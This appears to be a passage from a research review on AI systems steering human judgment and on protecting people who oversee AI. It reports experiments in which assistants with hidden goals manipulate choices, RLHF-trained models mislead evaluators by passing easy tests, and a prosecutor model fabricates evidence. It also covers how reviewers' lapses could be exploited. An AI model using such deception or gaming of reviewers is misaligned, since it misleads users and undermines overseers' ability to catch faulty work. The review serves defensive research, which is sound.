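If wrong presses with and without the adversary each had a reliability of 0.76 and correlated at 0.6, the reliability of the difference would be 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what is stable about a person but keeps the noise from both. Hedge and colleagues found this in a task where people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows. In the first group, reaction times had ICCs of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they didn't, but the slowdown had an ICC of 0.40.

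Collecting more data makes individual estimates more reliable. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, based on data from more than 250 people, shows that reliability rises with the number of trials and notes that a stable trait may take more than one session to measure. If errors in different sessions are independent, averaging four sessions would raise a reliability of 0.49 to 0.79. Better tasks also improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports reliable individual estimates from fewer than 100 trials per task, using tasks with an added step that made people process the distracting information.

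These remedies suit the baseline profile better than the steering rate. A person who has faced the same adversary four times may have worked out what it does, so repeated measurement could change the steering rate itself.

### Attractor Inversion

In *Attractor Inversion*, George and colleagues report that they can predict a person's susceptibility before an adversary begins. They fitted four-unit recurrent networks to behaviour in a two-option task and a go/no-go task, then looked at each network's fixed points.

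A fixed point is a level at which a network's preference stays the same when the same input keeps arriving. In Q-learning, for example, if a button never gives a reward, each press moves its value closer to 0, and once there it stays. If the button always gives a reward, the value settles at 1. Most of the fixed points George and colleagues studied are likewise attractors, meaning that behaviour settles towards them.

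The main result concerns the input "pressed this button, got nothing". For one of the buttons, the fixed point was −0.24 without an adversary and +1.11 with one. If these numbers are the log-odds of pressing that button, they correspond to probabilities of 44% and 75%. In that case, an ordinary player who kept getting nothing would drift slightly towards the other button, while a player steered by the adversary would mostly stay.

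According to one of the work's two abstracts, adversaries reshape the "entire attractor landscape" of human decisions, while the other reports a change only after unrewarded presses in the two-option task. The narrower description fits the numbers better, although the p-value for rewarded presses (0.396) doesn't prove that nothing changed there.

A moved fixed point needn't mean that the adversary altered how people learn. Take a Q-learner with a tendency to repeat its last press, which Ger and colleagues represent by adding a constant κ to the value of the last button pressed. After a long run of misses, that button's value is close to 0, and the log-odds of pressing it again are

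β × (0 + κ − value of the other button)

Let β be 5 and κ be 0.25. If the other button has a value of 0.3, the log-odds are −0.25. If an adversary has hidden that button's rewards and its value is only 0.03, the log-odds are +1.10. The player follows the same rule in both games but has had different experiences. A network fitted separately to each kind of game could represent that difference as different fixed points. These numbers were chosen to match the reported ones, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

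The go/no-go result is harder to connect with behaviour. The fixed point for the rare shape, which people should ignore, moved from −2.81 to +1.32. If these values are read as log-odds, the probability of pressing rose from 6% to 79%. But people averaged 11.7 errors against Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, so even if every error was a wrong press, they pressed for only a third of the 35 rare shapes. A fixed point describes what the network would do if the rare shape appeared over and over, which never happens in this task.

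The claim about individuals rests on a correlation of −0.60 between a person's baseline fixed points and their susceptibility. The abstracts don't give the sample size, the source of the data, or whether the prediction held for people whose data wasn't used to derive it. A correlation found and reported in the same small sample tends to shrink in a new one. The source matters too, because in the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues different people played with and without the adversary, so anyone using those records would have to simulate how far each individual moved.

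The reported slope of −0.86 "logits/logit" may also be a statistical artifact. The units suggest that George and colleagues compared the change in a fixed point with its starting value. Such a comparison tends to give a negative correlation even when nothing about the person predicts the change. Someone whose first measurement is low partly by chance will usually score higher the next time, which looks like a large shift.

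If that is how they calculated it, the two figures together imply that people's starting and final values correlated at only about 0.12. People would have ended up in much the same range wherever they began. That would be evidence of a powerful adversary, but starting values would be a poor predictor of who ended up most attached to the target.

George and colleagues also found that 36% of people resisted, and that these people were close to indifferent at baseline. They may have resisted because they ignored results, as someone choosing by coin toss would. Comparing the earnings of resistant and steered players when one button really is better would show whether resistance reflects good judgment or inattention.

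The proposed audit follows from these results. An auditor would fit a small network to the log of each user's choices, extract the fixed point for unrewarded presses, and flag any user whose fixed point drifts outside the range seen in ordinary use. An advantage of this method is that it requires only the log, not access to the system that sets the rewards.

It would need a lot of behavioural data, though, because the tiny networks of Ji-An and colleagues needed at least 500 trials from a single subject to outperform classical models. The drift that Schurr and colleagues measured is another problem, because users may move out of the reference range simply by getting better at a task. Users of an honest service may also move out of it if one option really is rewarded more often.

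In an audit of individual users, false alarms would probably outnumber real detections. Suppose 10 users in 1,000 are being steered, and the audit catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 58 people, 50 of them by mistake. Pooling the users of one service and testing whether their average has moved would be much more reliable, and would still answer an auditor's main question of whether the service is steering people.

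### Evidence for a personal risk profile

A modest correlation can support a sound conclusion about groups and still be nearly useless for predicting individuals. Suppose a baseline score correlates at 0.3 with the steering rate, and steering rates have a standard deviation of 17 points. The half of the players with higher scores would be steered about 8 points more on average than the other half. A study with a few hundred players could easily detect that difference, and it might reveal which habit the adversary exploits. But the score would correctly predict whether a player's steering rate is above or below the median only about 60% of the time.

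To test whether a personal profile predicts susceptibility, researchers would need to measure people's parameters on one day and have them face the adversary on another, so that one bad night's sleep couldn't affect both. They would fix the prediction rule using one group of people, test it on another, and compare its errors with those from predicting the average steering rate for everyone. At least some of the players would face the adversary again weeks later, with the target on a randomly chosen side, to show whether susceptibility lasts.

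The same people should also face a second adversary that uses different tactics, because the ranking of players could change completely from one adversary to the next. The fast learner in the earlier example, for instance, is easily put off by a run of misses and easily won back by a reward. A profile that predicts steering by only one adversary measures susceptibility to that adversary's tactics, and a high score doesn't mean the person is easy to manipulate in general.

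## AI agents that advise, explain and persuade

People who oversee AI mostly judge text, such as an answer, a program, or a recommendation with its reasons. Few researchers have studied adversaries in such settings. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt seriously with human factors. Musaffar and colleagues showed that the approach can work in these settings by training an assistant that lowered the scores of human teams. But when an agent can talk, it is much harder to show which weakness it has exploited.

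### What changes when the adversary can talk

The adversary in the two-button game has four possible moves on each trial, but an agent that converses has far more. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 ten-word sequences, and although most are nonsense, far too many sensible ones remain for a program to try them all. Researchers can instead have a language model propose replies and train a second model, called a reward model, to choose among them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this method in conversations about British politics. At each turn, the language model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This kind of search can find only tactics that the language model already uses occasionally.

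The reward model is the surrogate here. Its task is harder than predicting button presses because, although it was trained on 56,283 conversations, hardly any two conversations are alike. Using it to choose replies moved people's opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale when the language model was open, but only 0.6 points when it was commercial. The commercial models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

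Errors are also harder to define. Researchers can work out what an ideal learner would do in the button game, but nobody can calculate how far a perfect reasoner's view of immigration should move after ten minutes of argument. A good argument ought to change people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies influence by how it works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

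This definition suits a safety test, but it is too broad for finding flaws in judgment. Someone who believes a well-made lie may have reasoned correctly from the information they had. A study of flaws has to separate the effects of true arguments, false information and errors in reasoning, which can all produce the same change of mind.

### Explanations optimized to steer a decision

The closest counterpart to the button-game experiment is in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024), which fitted a model to people's decisions, optimized against it, and tested the result on new people. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. For each case they saw an AI model's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much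 each feature of the case had counted for or against the recommendation.

Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task, with 15 cases each. They trained a small neural network to predict these decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were correct 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then used the network's gradient, as in the attacks on images, to find explanations that made a chosen decision more likely. The recommendation stayed the same, and a penalty discouraged explanations that contradicted it.

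In the harmful version, the chosen decisions favoured one group over another. In the income task, the program tried to get participants to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women less. Li and Yin measured unfairness as the difference between the groups' error rates. If participants wrongly judged 30% of low-earning men and 10% of low-earning women to be high earners, the difference would be 20 percentage points. Control groups saw the same recommendations with explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP.

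The optimized explanations significantly increased unfairness as measured by wrong "yes" answers in the income and reoffending tasks, and by wrong "no" answers in the bias task. The evidence for the toxicity task was weaker (p < 0.1). In the helpful version, the program aimed for the decisions most likely to be right according to a method for combining human and AI judgments. Participants' accuracy improved significantly in every task except toxicity, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. These tests show that the explanations steered people's decisions, but statistical significance doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter.

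Participants rated the optimized explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones. They had little chance of noticing anything wrong, because they couldn't see how the AI model had reached its recommendation. The program built the optimized explanations from random numbers, so they had almost nothing to do with that process, and people who relied on them were relying on false information.

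The experiment needed another control group that saw unoptimized explanations equally unrelated to the AI model's reasoning. Real explanations may help people notice when a recommendation is unfair. If so, replacing them with any meaningless explanation would make people's decisions less fair. This group would serve the same purpose as the upside-down patterns in the vision experiments.

### Assistants with a hidden goal

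An agent that can talk may not need any training on people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might cost more than the stated budget, for instance, so participants had some way to spot it. They rated the options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

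The researchers told one assistant to serve the user's interests. They gave another the hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three used the language model GPT-4o.

In the financial problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden-goal assistant, 59.6% with the one that also had the tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the hidden-goal assistant and 35.8% for the neutral one, which would reduce the gap from 33 points to 26.) In the emotional problems, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The list of tactics made no clear difference. In the financial problems, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive with the tactics, compared with 13.2% without them, so the list may have made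 the assistant's motives easier to spot.

The gap between the hidden-goal and neutral assistants overstates the harm, because the neutral assistant helped people. In the financial problems, it got people to switch to the best option in 31.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the hidden-goal assistant. A comparison group that thought the problems over without an assistant would have shown how much of the gap came from harm. Participants also risked nothing by trusting the assistant, so their trust may have been a sensible way to save effort on someone else's hypothetical purchase.

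Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In one group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive. A third group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to the model.

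In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers asked for them, and 8.8% when they didn't. Yet people in the two conditions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed their opinions, signed a petition or gave up part of their bonus. Asking for manipulation did have some extra effect on beliefs about investments and supplements. As in the smaller experiment, whether the model had a goal seems to have mattered more than whether it used recognized manipulative tactics.

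Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other people or groups. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference. The model may have used guilt only when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

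### Why conversations full of facts persuade

The largest experiments suggest that language models persuade people mainly by giving them information. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models that focused on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's own moral values worked less well than that basic instruction, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.4 points.

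A model tended to persuade more when it made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per claim. But the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies.

The falsehoods may have been a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it didn't become more persuasive. This is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points.

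*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had weeks to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. After practising against the AI and studying its replies, 43 of the debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, still less than the AI did.

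The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. It then wrote about 55 words per message instead of 294, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People also seemed unable to tell which claims were false. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05).

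This is good evidence about what makes AI persuasive, but it doesn't show that people reasoned badly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why more claims persuade people: each claim may add a little support, more claims may make it likelier that a person hears the argument that matters to them, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, people could be reasoning well. Only the last is a shortcut that an adversary could exploit with weak arguments.

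That shortcut could mislead people even if every claim were true. Suppose 100 facts bear on a policy, 50 for it and 50 against. An advocate for either side could truthfully recite 37 facts in its favour, and a listener who took them as a fair sample would wrongly conclude that the evidence was lopsided. Anyone who knows how the advocate chose its facts should be as wary as Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge would be of a prosecutor who could choose which results to report.

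Researchers could test whether people count arguments instead of weighing them by having the AI restate some of its claims in different words. If the restated claims persuaded people as much as new information did, people would probably be taking this shortcut.

Political opinions also have no agreed right answers, so a change of mind can't be scored as correct or mistaken. The same is true of donations in a later charity experiment, where AI raised 14.7 pence more per person, out of a £1 bonus, than professional fundraisers did. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading matters for elections, but it offers little protection to a reviewer who approves an AI system's work right after reading the system's argument for it.

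### What training on approval finds

Experiments give some support to Bowkis and colleagues' argument that training on human approval leaves behind the errors reviewers are least likely to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings of a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to get higher predicted ratings. The reward model is again the surrogate for human raters, although here the developers want good answers.

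Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changed two language models that are small by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and were paid more for correct verdicts. The researchers already knew which answers and programs were right.

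Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the models' accuracy. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong work, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
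| Programs, simple tests like those evaluators write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these settings, evaluators gave the wrong verdict on 58.5% of all answers after training, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. Evaluators used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the work was correct. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the approval signal caused the problem, not the training process in general.

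The programming task shows fairly clearly what went wrong. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two of the simplest tests available. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed every test. Testing a few easy cases is a good way to catch ordinary mistakes, but it stops working once training has removed the mistakes those tests catch.

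The researchers built the evaluators' habit into the reward, so the training exploited a weakness they already knew about rather than discovering a new one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which may have made evaluators rely more on their tests. The experiment doesn't show how many of the extra errors came from each cause.

Later work is consistent with this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more answers received a perfect rating after training on feedback, but the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which people's preferences lead a model to agree with users more.

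In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the prosecutor in old London criminal trials, with another model as the juror. They rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how much it raised the juror's estimated probability of convicting. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify anything it made up.

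A small prosecutor model tried to persuade a sceptical juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%. The model raised that estimate to an average of 59% before training and 96% after. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training also made the model fabricate more when the researchers had it sell houses or give nutrition advice, which it hadn't been trained to do.

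The researchers classified the prosecutor's arguments into 42 strategies and compared the use of each with the juror's final belief, controlling for differences between cases, models and instructions. False evidence, misrepresentation and pressure to change the verdict were associated with some of the largest shifts in belief, but so was logical argument. Honest persuasion could therefore also earn a high reward, and the reward did not favour it over fabrication.

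No human juror took part, so the experiment doesn't show which errors people would make. It also classifies the prosecutor's tactics rather than jurors' errors. The same false claim might succeed because a juror didn't check the evidence, or because they checked it and misunderstood it.

### An experiment that would isolate the flaw

Most of these studies show that an agent can change what people think or choose, but few identify the error in judgment, if there was one. Researchers could learn more by combining the best features of each study. To find out why reviewers accept faulty programs, for example, they could use programs with known faults and randomly assign reviewers to receive no argument, an argument from an honest agent, or one from an agent trained to win approval.

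The two agents should use the same language model and defend the same programs, and their defenses should match in length, speed and number of claims. The honest agent would make only true statements and would not be trained to win approval. Both would defend sound programs as often as faulty ones, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would appear to have perfect judgment. Another agent would be trained to win approval but could use only a fixed set of verified facts, which would show how much of the effect depends on falsehoods.

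Suppose reviewers accept 30% of the faulty programs with no argument, 42% with the honest agent, 52% with the trained agent that is limited to true facts, and 60% with the unrestricted one. One-sided but honest argument would then raise acceptance by 12 percentage points, and training the agent to select and present true facts would add another 10. Allowing false statements would add the last 8, but reviewers may have believed those statements only because they had no way to check them.

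An ideal listener would help with those middle 10 points, as the ideal learner does in the button game. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a suitable design. In one experiment, the persuaders tried to persuade a rational program whose knowledge and inferences the researchers controlled. In another, people replaced the program and received preferences to act on. If a model persuades these people more easily than it persuades the program, something other than the information may be influencing them.

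The researchers would then classify the reviewers' mistakes instead of the agent's tactics, without knowing which agent each reviewer had faced. A reviewer might have ignored the cited evidence, tested only easy inputs, or accepted a conclusion that didn't follow. If the trained agent mainly increases one kind of mistake, that mistake is the likely weakness.

The last step is to look for the same mistake in a new task, with new people and no agent. If reviewers had tested programs only on easy inputs, the researchers could ask other people to check spreadsheets, some with errors that show up with ordinary entries and others with errors that show up only with unusual ones. If people catch most of the first kind and miss most of the second, the weakness isn't limited to programs or to one agent's way of arguing.

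## Using the findings to protect people who oversee AI

If reviewers make the same mistake in a new task, with no agent pushing them towards it, researchers have found a weakness worth defending against. To protect reviewers from it, researchers need to reproduce the mistake in realistic oversight work, choose a remedy and test it on new people. Then they need to train a new adversary against people who have the remedy, because a remedy that stops only the old strategy may be easy to get around.

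### From a weakness to a defence

The adversary in the key-pressing task learned to put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people's attention had faded. People who audit AI systems could have a similar problem. AISI's research agenda points out that nearly all the cases an auditor sees may be fine, which makes it hard to keep watching for the rare failure.

Researchers could test whether the weakness also appears in code review by asking programmers to review 200 code changes, 20 of which contain a known fault. Half the programmers, chosen at random, would get the faults spread evenly, and the other half would get most of them in the last 50 changes. If the first group missed 30% of the faults and the second missed 45%, timing would matter in code review too.

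The remedy should suit the weakness. A warning about manipulation is unlikely to help someone whose attention is fading, but a break after every 50 changes might. Reviewers who test programs only on easy inputs need a different remedy, such as a checklist that includes testing at least one unusual input.

The trial needs new programmers, randomly assigned to take breaks or to work straight through. Researchers should count the faults that programmers miss and the good changes they reject, then count both again some weeks later.

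To retrain the adversary, researchers would first fit a new surrogate to records of programmers who took breaks, because the old one only models people who work straight through. The retrained adversary might learn to put faults just before each break. Suppose programmers facing the old adversary missed 45% of the faults without breaks and 30% with them, but programmers with breaks miss 43% against the retrained one. The extra training alone could account for some of that increase, so researchers would also need to test programmers without breaks against an adversary with the same extra training. If those programmers miss 46%, breaks now reduce the miss rate by 3 percentage points, compared with 15 before.

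*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) tested automated detectors of online influence campaigns by freezing each one and training new attackers against it. In the worst case, a detector trained in the ordinary way missed 81% of the attacks, while the best detector, which had trained against attackers that kept adapting, missed 23%. Another detector, which had trained alongside only one kind of attacker, missed 31% of attacks of that kind but 64% of attacks of a different kind. A trial with people should therefore also retrain the adversary from several starting points.

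As of December 2026, no published study appears to have found a weakness with a trained adversary and then protected overseers against it. Musaffar and colleagues trained an adversary against teams but tested no defence. In the main trials of defences against AI persuasion, researchers simply told language models to persuade people and didn't train a new opponent afterwards, so the results show how well a defence works against one fixed opponent.

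### Telling suspicion from discernment

A reviewer can accept fewer wrong answers by judging better or by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. As Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*, it came out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. Its measure of discernment is called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"):

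d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An overseer who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0.

Suppose an overseer accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. After a warning about manipulation, the overseer accepts 70% and 20%.

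Before: z(90%) − z(40%) = 1.53

After: z(70%) − z(20%) = 1.37

The warning halved the number of wrong answers the overseer accepted, but the overseer is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and possibly a little worse. The warning raised the criterion, which is the amount of evidence the overseer requires before accepting an answer. The usual measure of the criterion, minus the average of the two z values, moved from −0.51, a leaning towards acceptance, to 0.16, a slight leaning towards rejection.

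Greater suspicion may still be worthwhile. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, the warned overseer accepts 20 fewer wrong answers but rejects 180 more right ones. That could be a good trade if a wrong answer might destroy a database, but not if it only contains a spelling mistake. An employer who wants that trade can tell reviewers to be stricter without finding any weakness in their judgment.

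The fall in d′ is also small enough to be noise. If judgments are independent, a study would need about 1,100 right and 1,100 wrong answers per condition for a difference this size to be statistically significant.

The gap between the two acceptance rates is a poor substitute for d′. In the example, the gap is 50 points both times. If an overseer goes from accepting 98% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones to accepting 89% and 50%, d′ barely changes (from 1.21 to 1.23), but the gap grows from 18 points to 39. The psychologist Philip Higham warns that comparing average ratings can mislead researchers in this way. He recommends measures such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which can use an overseer's confidence ratings. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one.

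### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to warn people that a model may try to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who discussed politics with a language model instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a short warning that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side.

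The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would take, but this protected them no better than the general warning did.

Participants' trust in AI in general didn't fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the protection was fairly specific. But every model in the experiments was used to persuade, so participants who ignored all of its output would have looked fully protected. A group that talked to a balanced model would have shown whether warned participants still learned from good information. The experiments also measured attitudes only right after the conversation, but an overseer needs protection that lasts through months of work.

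### Inoculation and how fast it fades

Besides warning people, psychological inoculation shows them a weakened form of a misleading argument and explains what is wrong with it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how long the effect lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people.

In the first experiment, people read a text that prepared them for the false claim that scientists disagree about the causes of global warming. The second used a game that teaches six misinformation techniques, and the others used videos about manipulative emotional language. The table gives the difference between the inoculated and control groups as Cohen's d, which is a different measure from d′.

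| Format | Immediately | 8–9 days later | 29 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant |
| Video (last experiment) | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 |

The text had an advantage because participants later saw the same claim it had prepared them for. Overseers rarely know in advance which false claim an AI system will make, so the game and the video are probably better guides to protecting them.

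A second session about nine days after the first can slow the decline in resistance. After 29 days, the effect of the video was 0.44 for people who had also seen a reminder of how the manipulation works, and 0.26 for those whose second video reminded them of the danger without explaining the technique again. Memory predicted lasting resistance better than motivation did. Repeating a general warning every month may therefore help employees less than explaining the technique again.

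Repeated testing seems to help too. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a game wore off after two months, but lasted three months when participants took repeated tests.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation improves discernment. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call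 any item false and no better at judging which items were false.

Stafford notes that all 33 experiments in the favourable analysis came from one extended research group. If the group's false headlines were all unrealistically easy to recognize, for example, more experiments of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem. In the unfavourable analysis, discrimination improved after three to four weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the fading in the table. Neither analysis shows how inoculation would affect people who review code or an agent's plans, so a trial with those reviewers has to measure d′ directly.

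### Lessons and practice with feedback

A lesson can teach a procedure instead of describing a threat. *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) tested a three-minute lesson that tells people to reason for themselves before relying on AI and to check important information with an independent source. Of the 151 participants, 76 took this lesson and 75 took one of the same length on passwords, software updates and similar topics. On an 18-question test immediately afterwards, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%. The difference of 7.9 percentage points (d = 0.52, p = 0.0017) is about one and a half questions.

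Because the study used an active control group, merely sitting through a security lesson can't explain the gain. But some of the test closely resembled the lesson. The lesson told people to confirm urgent requests through a different channel, and the best answer to an email asking for gift cards was to check with the chief executive in person or through official channels. Only two of the five areas tested showed a significant gain on their own. The test asked people what they would do, and none of them faced an AI system trying to mislead them.

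The lesson does not appear to have made people more suspicious in general, though the evidence is limited. Two of the statements that participants judged were plainly true, one about the launch of the Hubble telescope and one about the last episode of *Friends*. People who took the lesson did 2 points worse on the first and 11 points better on the second.

Aydin recommends that AI companies display "Think First, Verify Always" as a standard prompt. However, the trial tested a lesson, not a prompt, and people may soon stop reading text that appears on every screen.

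More active training has also reduced persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model going through training then had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI agent than the control group. If half the control group gave in, about 37% of the trained group would have. Persuasion fell in every scenario, including a request for a charitable donation that the researchers considered ethical, so some of the effect may have been resistance to requests in general. Trained participants who did agree to donate gave more, though.

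Practice with feedback, which sounds more promising than a lesson, had no significant effect on discrimination or suspicion in the unfavourable analysis of 30 experiments. But news headlines may be a poor test of feedback. Learning that one headline was false teaches little about the next, while a programmer who sees the input that breaks a program can look for similar faults elsewhere. A trial could give one group of reviewers the correct verdict after each program, a second group the verdict and the input that exposes the fault, and a third no feedback. All three would then review new programs without feedback the next day and a month later.

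The same analysis found that paying people for accuracy improved their discrimination without making them more suspicious. But pay can't be a complete remedy, because models trained to win human approval misled evaluators who earned more for correct verdicts.

### Checklists and forced delay

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects remedies that slow overseers down at the right moment. An overseer might have to write down a verdict before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor the verdict. Or the software might prompt the overseer to name the assumption an approval depends on. The paper draws these remedies from research on human–computer interaction but gives no effect sizes for them, so they still need to be tested.

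Forced delays reduce how much work reviewers can check, which a short experiment may not show. AISI lists as an open question whether more time to reflect helps alignment training, given that slower raters produce less data. Suppose a reviewer checks 60 changes a day, a tenth of them faulty, and catches 60% of the faults, or 3.6 a day. If a forced delay raises the share caught to 70% but halves the number of changes reviewed, the reviewer catches only 2.1 a day. The delay helps only if every change has to wait for review anyway, or if the employer hires more reviewers.

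One trial could separate the effect of waiting from the effect of thinking first. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to wait one minute, write down their own verdict beforehand, do both, or do neither. If the wait alone does nothing, the employer can drop it and keep the written verdict.

### Second reviewers

A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. Suppose the overseer who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones works with a colleague who has the same rates, and an answer passes only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, the pair accepts 81% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, and d′ rises from 1.53 to 1.87. If their decisions correlate at 0.41 on each type of answer, the pair accepts 85% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones, and d′ rises only to 1.67.

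In a study with 416 human raters and 3,957 safety-related questions, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and AI models. The errors of two AI models from different companies correlated at 0.60, so a person adds more to one model's judgment than a second model does. Choosing correctly between the person and the AI on every question would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the AI alone to 78.0%, but the automatic methods they tried for making this choice did slightly worse on average than the better source alone.

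A trained adversary makes it harder to find reviewers whose mistakes are independent, because it searches for mistakes that most people make. Two reviewers who catch different ordinary faults may both miss one that the adversary has selected. Researchers should therefore use faults selected by the adversary to estimate how much a second reviewer helps, and keep each reviewer from seeing the other's verdict.

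### AI critics

The most encouraging trial of a defence, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), gave people an AI critic. In the trial, 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with the help of an AI agent. In half of each person's tasks, the agent had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the weaker candidate. For some participants, a second model (the "warden") read the conversation and privately advised them when it detected manipulation, but it couldn't block anything.

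The hidden-goal agents succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. Unlike most studies of warnings, this one also included honest agents, and their success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. If honest agents had succeeded 90% of the time without the warden, d′, a measure of discernment, would have risen from 0.89 to 1.41. So the warden probably made people more discerning as well as more cautious.

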